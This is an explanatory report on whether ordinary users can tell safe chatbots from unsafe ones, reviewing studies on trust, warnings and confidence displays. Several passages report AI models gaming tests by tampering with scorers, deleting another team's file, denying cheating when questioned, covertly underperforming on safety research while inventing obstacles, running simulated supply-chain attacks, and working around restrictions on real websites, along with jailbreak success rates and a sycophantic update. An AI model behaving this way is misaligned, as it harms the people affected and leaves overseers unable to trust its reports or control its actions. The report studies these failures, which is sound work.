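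Human projection makes people overreact to silly mistakes, but it might help Marta here. If a solicitor falsely claimed to have read a lease, she would stop relying on the solicitor's word about other work too. She would be right to do the same with the chatbot, although she needn't conclude that it meant to deceive her. None of the experiments above tested whether users react more strongly to a false claim like this than to a harmless blunder. If they don't, a developer could win back their trust by teaching a model to count letters, even if the model still claimed to have read files it had never opened.

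## Can users tell a safe system from an unsafe one?

Users mostly come across a chatbot's mistakes by accident, but some test it with trick questions or requests it ought to refuse. If people can tell a safe system from an unsafe one at all, they should do it best when they are looking for mistakes.

### Users who go looking for problems

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Using a tool supplied by the researchers, participants talked to the chatbot about whatever they liked and flagged anything that seemed wrong. They had 551 conversations, about two each, mostly on subjects from their everyday lives.

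Users who looked for problems in a chatbot often failed to find the ones they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found any problems. Even initial sceptics could change their minds quickly. Users who trusted the chatbot most at the start flagged the fewest problems.

A person who expects a chatbot to be full of prejudice and finds none should think a little better of it, and so should someone who expects three faults and finds one. But two conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 78%, at 95% confidence, by the exact version of the rule of three.

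The result also depends on how good the test is. Suppose an amateur's questions would expose a biased chatbot one time in ten and would never make a fair one look biased. If she starts 50% sure that the chatbot is biased, a clean result should lower that only to 47%. An expert whose questions would expose the bias nine times in ten could go from 50% to 9% after a clean result.

Most people's tests seem closer to the amateur's. In *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland article about the study, Tolsdorf says lay users lack effective strategies at first, especially for subtle harms such as implicit bias or manipulation. They tend to look for obvious problems. A user might confirm that the chatbot won't explain how to build a bomb but miss a social bias in its other answers. Marta's question about a nerve agent also tested for an obvious problem.

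Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that people also read too much into each answer, because they take it as deliberate and reasoned when it is partly random.

The study measured perceived trustworthiness, not how well the chatbot would withstand professional red-teaming, so it can't show that the final ratings were too high. But ratings that rise whether or not people find a problem are probably a poor guide to how many problems there are.

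### A chatbot altered to give bad advice

A chatbot that really has gone wrong should be easier to notice. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, told 15 people they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot. Each person used it for five tasks on a work laptop, setting up the password, firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and screen lock in an order that varied from person to person. For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a model that gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to one they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock.

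Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Lit and colleagues also report that participants completed 16 of the 30 tasks using bad advice. These figures don't quite match, since eight people following it twice and four following it once would make 20 tasks. The lower count may leave out tasks that people considered unfinished.

Participants sensed a difference, trusting the chatbot in 34 of the 42 rated tasks with the good model but only 11 of 28 with the bad one. They were best at judging advice they could reason about. Five of the six people who got the bad advice on screen locks distrusted it, but four of six trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, perhaps because extra layers of defence sound sensible.

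Yet nobody reported suspecting that the chatbot had been switched, and several people followed advice they distrusted. One participant, who knew nothing about firewalls, followed the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Participants also judged the chatbot by whether it told them correctly where to click. Both models usually did, so a dangerous recommendation could come with accurate directions for carrying it out.

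A sample of 15 people is too small to establish how common this is. If 12 of 15 followed some bad advice, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The participants had no internet access, and the researchers had told them to imagine that their employer supplied the chatbot. Some probably followed its advice because they had no other information. Since everyone started with the good model, the experiment can't show whether starting with it made them easier to mislead.

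*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 502 participants, which found that malicious chatbots can get people to disclose private details. This is a different harm, but users would also prevent it if they could reliably recognise a malicious chatbot.

### What independent testers find

Professional testers find large differences between systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 leading models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried. But for some kinds of malicious request, getting around one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort as for another model released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest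 picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that worked even against the best-defended systems. In October it reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for freely downloadable models of proteins, though further training might undo it.

A user would have little chance of noticing the 40-fold difference, since both models may refuse a blunt question straight away.

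In one recent case, the public couldn't have noticed a repair to a model's safety. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model for biological misuse. With OpenAI's outer filters off, an early variant rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout, so a member of the public would have got a refusal before and after the repair, even though the earlier refusals depended almost entirely on the filters.

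Other tests measure whether models cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, which covers both attempts to misuse models and how models behave as agents. In the cheating test, agents get ordinary tasks that they could appear to complete by taking an improper shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores them, which developers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, and that the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

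| Model | Safeguards broken, chemical weapons (per attempt) | Safeguards broken, biological weapons (per attempt) | Cheated on ordinary tasks (per run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – | – | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 62.8% |

The three models with figures in every column rank in the same order on all three tests. Three models, two of them from the same company, are too few to show that the tests measure a single quality called safety.

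Anthropic research in August found that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian.

### Could ordinary use reveal such differences?

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is wide enough that a user who noticed every instance of cheating could discover it almost at once. Suppose she has either GPT-6.2 Astra or another model and at first considers the two equally likely. The table shows roughly how many tasks in a row would have to go well before she could be 95% sure she had Astra.

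| Other model | If she notices every instance of cheating | If she notices one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 3 | 93 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 39 | 820 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) | 970 | 19,600 |

The right-hand column is probably closer to real life, because an agent that cheats often leaves the user with what looks like a finished job. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The person who gave it the task would see more free space, but the other team would find its file missing and might not know why.

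These calculations also assume that the user gives the system tasks like those in the test. Gray Swan's scenarios include a way to cheat, which is mostly absent from a task like writing to a tenant, so in daily use every model should cheat less often and the models should be harder to tell apart. Marta, who writes letters, has almost no chance of recognising the worst models, although a programmer who runs an agent on hundreds of tasks and reads what it changed has a realistic chance.

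Users also can't rely on a system's own account of its behaviour. AISI tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) explains that AISI counts an action as cheating if the rules forbid it or it falls outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When testers questioned the models afterwards, the models often didn't admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI's tasks and definition differ from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

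### Do popular chatbots do better on safety tests?

Brand names are a poor guide to a system's safety, though people who can't test a system themselves might rely on its popularity, assuming that millions of users would have abandoned a bad one. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known companies in the field. But Google is at least as well known, and its models' cheating rates ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user who hears that "Gemini" is popular still doesn't know which of these models she will be using.

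Preference rankings, such as Chatbot Arena's, at least compare specific models, but no published study appears to have checked whether those rankings match results like Gray Swan's. Some agreement is plausible, because the companies with the most skill and money can improve both a model's writing and its safeguards.

There are also reasons to expect a model's rank on Chatbot Arena not to reflect its safety. Pasch found that the site's voters seldom prefer a refusal on ethical grounds, so a model that refuses dangerous requests more often will lose votes when people send them. Voters also see only one reply or a short exchange, so they can't reward a model for safe behavior outside it, such as leaving another team's files alone. And Cheng and colleagues found that people give better ratings to a chatbot that takes their side, which means a developer could raise its model's rank by making it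 more sycophantic.

A high position in a ranking based on user votes is at most weak evidence that a model is safe. It would be stronger evidence if someone compared models of similar ability and found that the safer ones got more votes.

### Has anyone compared impressions with robustness?

No published study appears to have asked people how safe several chatbots are and compared their answers with the chatbots' measured robustness. Tolsdorf and colleagues measured people's impressions, and AISI and Gray Swan measure the robustness of the systems. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence with a model's actual performance, but they studied accuracy rather than safety.

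Lit and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because they knew which of their two models was unsafe and recorded whether people trusted each one. But they had deliberately made that model unsafe, and they didn't measure the robustness of either. And people rated the trustworthiness of instructions for one task, which is a narrower judgment than whether the chatbot is safe.

Researchers could fairly easily compare users' safety ratings with test results. Each person would use one of many chatbots for a week, with its name hidden, and then rate its safety separately for everyday advice, misuse and unsupervised work. Researchers could check whether the average ratings rank the chatbots in the same order as the tests. Gray Swan's cheating test covers 20 models, so a correlation would need to be above about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance. Its test of chemical safeguards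 covers 54 models, so a correlation of about 0.27 would be enough.

The researchers would also have to control for how capable each chatbot is. If people simply rated the most capable chatbots as safest, and those chatbots happened to have the best safeguards, the ratings would match the tests even though nobody had perceived anything about safety. People would then overrate the safety of a very capable model with poor safeguards.

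### Conduct that most users never see

Ordinary users weren't present for some of the most worrying AI behaviour of 2026. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would go beyond its instructions in simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people will use. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, writes that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

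AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such actions, so 29.2% is not the finished product's rate. Every action was also simulated. But a few weeks earlier, AISI had disclosed that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Stokel-Walker identifies the agents' models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

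In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported in October that it had found similar conduct by Claude, which had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

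In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, whose system marked it as spam. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took that long even with full records of what its model had done, so a person chatting with Claude about leases had no chance of finding out. The incidents are relevant to the safety Marta would need if she gave an agent access to her mailbox. They don't show that Claude does such things in ordinary conversation, where it usually can't send anything to anyone.

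OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a failure that looks like ordinary mediocre work. GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research on making models more capable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI links the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

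A user could learn little from one bad result here, because the model failed at most of the items either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%, a researcher would need about 490 independent items of each kind, matched for difficulty, and few people outside a laboratory would collect them.

Yet OpenAI's staff did notice the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, while the company's automated monitors mostly missed this behaviour. The staff were experts who used the model heavily on work they understood well, so they were in a much better position than most users to notice. Still, the suspicions they formed from using the model were right.

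### When users notice first

Ordinary users have also spotted problems that formal tests missed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of it effusively praising bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talked to the model informally before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no formal test for sycophancy, so it had no measurements to support the testers' impression, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

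Part of the cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been keeping it in check. So users rewarded flattery one reply at a time and then objected to it in public. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because someone rating a reply is judging whether she likes it, and may not know that the chatbot is telling everyone else that they are brilliant too. People could see that the praise was worthless once they compared screenshots.

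Complaints about Claude later that year also stemmed from real faults. In August 2025, users began to say that its answers had got worse, and Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models. According to its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. This bug affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour, at the end of August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

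Anthropic's own tests didn't show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first complaints were also hard to tell apart from the usual ones. The bugs affected different models on different hardware, so some users had no trouble and users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

People correctly noticed that the model had changed, but they couldn't see why from their conversations, and many guessed wrong. A common theory was that Anthropic had deliberately made the model worse to save money when demand was high, which the company denied.

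The Claude bugs affected the quality of answers, so complaints about them are weak evidence of whether users could detect weak safeguards. The GPT-4o episode is more relevant to safety, since flattery can harm someone who is making a dangerous decision. In both cases, people were comparing the chatbot with its own recent behaviour, which they knew well. That is much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar system is safe.

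### Why many users can find what one can't

Researchers call this sort of discovery everyday auditing. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea and studied cases in which ordinary users found harmful behaviour that formal audits had missed. Users don't need to know how the system works to do this. Someone notices something odd and tells other people, who try to reproduce it and argue about the explanation. Sometimes the company then makes a change.

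In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's tool for cropping large photographs seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and thousands of people began posting test images. Twitter had checked the tool for bias before releasing it and found none. The company analysed it again in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), found a 4% difference in favour of white people, and stopped cropping most photographs automatically. The users were right that the tool was biased, but the most popular examples made the bias look almost absolute because people share striking images and ignore the rest.

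A large group of users is more likely than a single user to find a system's faults. A million people will ask about things, and use wordings, that no tester would think of. And if only one user in 10,000 notices a fault, a million users will still include about 100 who do.

Having many complaints also helps a company separate a real change from noise. Suppose 2,000 users complain about flattery on a normal day (the figures here are invented). If complaints were independent, the daily total would typically vary by about 45, so an update that led another 1,000 people to complain would stand out immediately, although no single complaint could prove anything. Real complaints are far from independent, because people repeat what they have just read. A rumour that a chatbot has become worse can cause a surge of complaints even when nothing is wrong, so a company has to look for other evidence before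 it believes them.

Gray Swan's public competitions, which pay people to get past models' safeguards, deliberately bring together the same advantages. In one run with AISI in spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. For another group of 26 models, the company's tracker lists 4,508 participants, of whom only 1,179 ever succeeded. Together they found 157,308 failures, but nearly three quarters of the participants, many presumably hoping for a prize, would have had none to report from their own experience.

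Collective detection has a limit, however. If a failure is invisible to each user, a million users are no better than one.

| Fault | What an ordinary user could see | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Extravagant praise | Informal testers had doubts, then users compared screenshots |
| Claude's bugs in 2025 | Worse answers, stray foreign characters | Users complained and engineers found the causes |
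| GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research | Almost nothing, outside that research | OpenAI staff noticed and matched tests confirmed it |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Nothing | Anthropic investigated its own records |
| Early GPT-6.2 Astra variant that rarely refused | Nothing, because filters refused anyway | SecureBio tested it with the filters off |

Collections of users' reports show the same pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents in which people say that an AI agent misbehaved, mostly from programmers' forums. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into overlapping categories. Destructive actions account for 622 of them, and backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, account for 15. A programmer soon notices a missing folder, but someone has to read the code closely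 to find a backdoor, so we can't tell from the 15 reports how many backdoors there are, though they may well be much rarer than destructive actions.

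## How can deployers correct mistaken impressions?

Deployers know much more about their chatbots than users can find out by chatting, so they can try to correct mistaken impressions by sharing what they know. But users may not believe them, or may believe them and carry on as before. Suppose Marta's chatbot displays a line about its mistakes in legal matters. She might trust its reading of a lease less after seeing it, but her tenants benefit only if she opens the lease before she sends a notice.

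A remedy can change both and still do harm if it makes her reject the chatbot's correct answers along with its wrong ones. Most experiments on remedies measure how much people trust a chatbot's accuracy or rely on its advice. None of the experiments described below tested whether a remedy gives people a more accurate idea of how well a chatbot resists misuse or how it behaves when unobserved.

### Warning labels

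*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of warnings against sycophancy. In it, 2,610 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Hidden instructions made the chatbot treat everyone's conduct as reasonable and justified, as in Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiments on agreement. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

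The table shows each banner's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). An effect of 0.18 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the banner would report less trust about 55% of the time.

| | "AI, not human" | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
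| Trust in its performance | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain notice had no detectable effect. The warnings about agreement slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, including in its honesty and goodwill, which is this experiment's closest measure of beliefs about safety. But they didn't reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to apologise.

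The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. These drops are nearly the same size, though only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right reach 0.19 and 0.20, so the data can't rule out an effect above that threshold. The warnings may have helped a little in a way the experiment couldn't confirm, but they would still be a weak remedy.

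Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot influences people by making them feel understood, a feeling the warnings left unchanged. They cite research in which flattery affected people who had recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Marta could read the banner, agree with it, and still think she is right about the scratched floor.

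Many people don't take in a disclaimer. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a fictional chatbot explained nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half the participants also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. Both groups rated the chatbot about equally trustworthy and its information about equally credible. More than half of all participants failed a question about what they had read about the sources, but excluding those participants made no real difference to the results. The chatbot's information was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would have helped anyone reject a false answer.

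People can also believe a label and remain just as easy to persuade. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels on messages about US policy. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, 92% of participants believed the label about who wrote the message, but it didn't change how persuasive the message was. The wording may be partly responsible, because the label attributed the text to an "expert AI model", which sounds like a recommendation.

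Labeling an AI bot can raise trust in what it says. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed social media posts to 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China. A simple label identifying an account as an AI bot raised trust in the bot's replies, while one on AI-generated news pictures lowered trust in the news. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to test a label in the product where it will appear.

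Several laws rely on notices, though there is little evidence that a notice alone corrects too much trust. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The EU's AI Act set August 2026 as the starting date for a similar duty, and China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. People may have a right to know that they are talking to a machine, whether or not knowing changes what they do.

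### A short lesson

In one study, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works did not reduce pupils' over-reliance on its wrong recommendations, though teaching people how chatbots work might still help more than a one-line warning. For *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested 36 pupils in their last year of school in Estonia. Nineteen spent about four minutes on a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then worked on eight mathematics puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation they could accept or reject. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

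| | General introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected a correct recommendation | 19% | 37% |

The difference in how often pupils accepted wrong recommendations could easily be due to chance, but the difference for correct ones was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made pupils more suspicious but no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Those who read the introduction accepted correct recommendations 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 14 points for those who read the lesson.

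This would matter more with a better chatbot. If the same rates held for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, pupils with the introduction would accept or reject its answers correctly in 79% of cases, and pupils with the lesson in 63%. A sample of 36 people is too small to establish the size of this loss, and only 10 of the 72 schools that the researchers invited took part. The lesson may also have failed to teach pupils about ChatGPT's limitations, because those who read it didn't report knowing significantly more about them.

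Other lessons have worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that a system performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. It told people *when* to be careful, which is what Lee and See mean by specificity. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it can't help users choose which to check.

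### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can be more specific than a banner by expressing doubt about particular answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, with access to the web. One group worked without AI. The others also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one of these groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers assigned the phrases to answers at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

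Expressing doubt in the first person lowered people's agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. It changed how people used the AI's answers without detectably changing their general view of its trustworthiness, which is almost the reverse of what the warnings about sycophancy did.

The benefit came mainly from questions the AI got wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

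| Share of people's final answers that were correct | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same questions) | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person doubt: answers without the phrase | 92% | 44% |
| AI with first-person doubt: answers with the phrase | 89% | 52% |

Opening an answer with an expression of doubt reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI gave a wrong answer that opened this way, people still got the question wrong 48% of the time, compared with 35% for people who had no AI.

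The phrase also reduced users' willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a 5-point scale. The impersonal wording caused no such fall, but its overall effects on agreement and accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. If a deployer chose between the two by asking users which system they would rather use, it would pick the wording with weaker evidence of an effect on agreement and accuracy.

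Expressions of doubt should help most when they match the model's actual confidence, as the re-analysis by Steyvers and colleagues suggests. They are therefore worth adding only if the model can identify which of its answers are unreliable.

Users also have to understand what a confidence display means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about how a chatbot might display its confidence. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right, and others thought it meant how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

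The same researchers then showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a right or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble, source icons, source icons plus a sentence about the evidence, or nothing. Confidence labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, but the gap was tiny (d = 0.13). These averages combine high-confidence and low-confidence versions, which may have pushed trust in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence of whether a low rating makes people careful.

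Participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5. One wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust depended overwhelmingly on correctness, and the kind of indicator no longer mattered.

### Prompts to check

Since people often don't check a chatbot's answers on their own, a deployer can ask them to. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues tested this on 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Half saw screenshots of an ordinary chatbot. The other half saw the same answers with source labels and a short note advising them to check with authoritative sources or a professional. The additions raised people's stated intention to check from 4.41 to 4.72 on a 7-point scale and slightly lowered how trustworthy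 the chatbot seemed. Their intention to rely on the answer didn't change significantly. More people who saw the additions opened a panel of source information, 42% against 27%, but after adjustment for other factors, that difference could be due to chance.

People who intend to check a chatbot's replies may not do so. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying everyday behaviour by testing a browser extension that sends each chatbot reply to a second language model, by default one from a different company. The second model looks for 14 kinds of problem, including hallucination, flattery and false claims about what the chatbot has done. Forty-five frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude installed the extension for two weeks. In the first week it recorded problems without showing them to users, and in the second it displayed a small flag under the affected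 reply.

Of the 45 participants, 44 said the flags had made them more aware of possible harms. Participants also came to believe chatbots were right slightly less often, though their overall trust hardly changed. Their behaviour changed less. They asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot in 10.8% of cases after a visible flag and 8.7% after a silent one, although the difference varied too much between participants to be statistically significant. The chat logs would not have captured checks made on other websites, but participants reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, perhaps because the extension seemed to be doing the checking for them.

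The study had no comparison group. The researchers also paid participants a bonus of up to $40 for rating the flags, so ordinary users would probably give the flags less attention.

The extension flagged 44% of replies, mostly for minor concerns, and flags that common are easy to ignore. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of replies contain a serious error and the extension flags 90% of those. Only about 10% of flagged replies would then contain a serious error, and the rest would look like false alarms to a user who cared only about serious errors.

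On other replies, the extension displayed "No issues detected", which some participants took as proof that the reply was accurate or safe. One said it "makes me trust the information more". With the same invented numbers, only 0.9% of unflagged replies would contain a serious error, so a little extra trust in them would be reasonable. It would be unreasonable to extend that trust to the chatbot's behavior outside the conversation, such as whether it would help a poisoner.

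Lack of time limits what any prompt can achieve. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer about research to the evidence for it. Participants had about twenty minutes for their tasks, and more than half said lack of time was one reason they didn't use the interface properly. One said the deadline had made them rely more on the AI. Marta, who has a letter to post at five, would have the same problem.

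The content of the prompt also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several ways of making people stop and think about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People missed errors most often after "what if" questions and least often after prompts that drew attention to the plan's assumptions. This was the only statistically significant difference in over-reliance between the groups.

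### Making the chatbot slower to use

Some designers go further and deliberately make chatbots harder to use, which they call friction. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short texts with six such chatbots. One required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the prompt. Another made people draft their own answer before they saw the chatbot's. A third showed its reply only while the user held down four keys at once, and a fourth showed it for 15 seconds each time the user unlocked it. The fifth gave only one sentence per turn, and the sixth replied only with questions.

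All six versions increased people's workload and the time they took. People needed 3.15 minutes on average with an ordinary chatbot and more than twice that with the 20-word minimum. Every version was slower on average than writing without AI, which removes one of the main reasons for using a chatbot. But people felt the text was more their own, and with most versions they remembered more of it.

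Users also found ways around the obstacles. One met the minimum length by typing repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier output. The 20-word minimum increased frustration most, closely followed by the 15-second lock. Having to draft an answer first increased it least.

The experiment measured ownership and memory, not whether people caught wrong answers, so it is weak evidence that friction corrects mistaken trust. The same obstacle helped some people think but hindered others, so deployers have good reason to reserve friction for the few moments when a mistake would be serious.

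Deployers can also make a chatbot look less human, but this didn't consistently improve people's decisions in experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux.

### Feedback where the answer is known

Finding out that an answer was wrong changes trust far more than any label does. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, the gap in trust between right and wrong answers was 0.08 standard deviations before participants learned which answers were wrong, and 1.9 afterwards. Jones and colleagues found that feedback also changed whether people followed an adviser.

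A deployer seldom knows which of a chatbot's answers are wrong. But ordinary software can check some things immediately, such as a sum, a weekday, whether an email was sent, or whether a quoted sentence appears in an uploaded lease. The chatbot could display the result next to the answer. For questions of judgement, the deployer could offer new users a few practice cases with known answers, chosen to show where the system fails. No one appears to have tested such practice cases with a commercial chatbot. They could also mislead users, who might see six failures in ten cases and think that the chatbot is wrong 60% of the time.

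### Evidence from outside the chat

Marta can't learn about misuse from feedback on her own questions, however accurate, so she needs results from people who have tested for it. Developers publish some of these results in system cards, but mostly for specialists. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) questions what a score of 85% on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, would mean to an everyday user, and recommends simpler summaries. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the shorter documents that accompany models on the sharing website Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and how its developers had measured its performance. They often mentioned safety tests but rarely described them in depth, so there is often little to summarise.

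No published experiment appears to have tested whether ordinary chatbot users read system cards or incident reports, or behave differently afterwards. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler label, a "trustworthy AI" certificate, in three experiments. The certificate raised people's trust in a system and their intention to use it, and the effect was stronger when the certificate listed its underlying principles. People who had seen a certified system also trusted uncertified ones less.

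Other results are mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* lists studies in which labels had no effect on trust, and describes a proposed tipping point above which a system already seems so trustworthy that a label adds no further trust. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that labels mattered more to people when the stakes were high, and could ease concerns about privacy more readily than concerns about performance.

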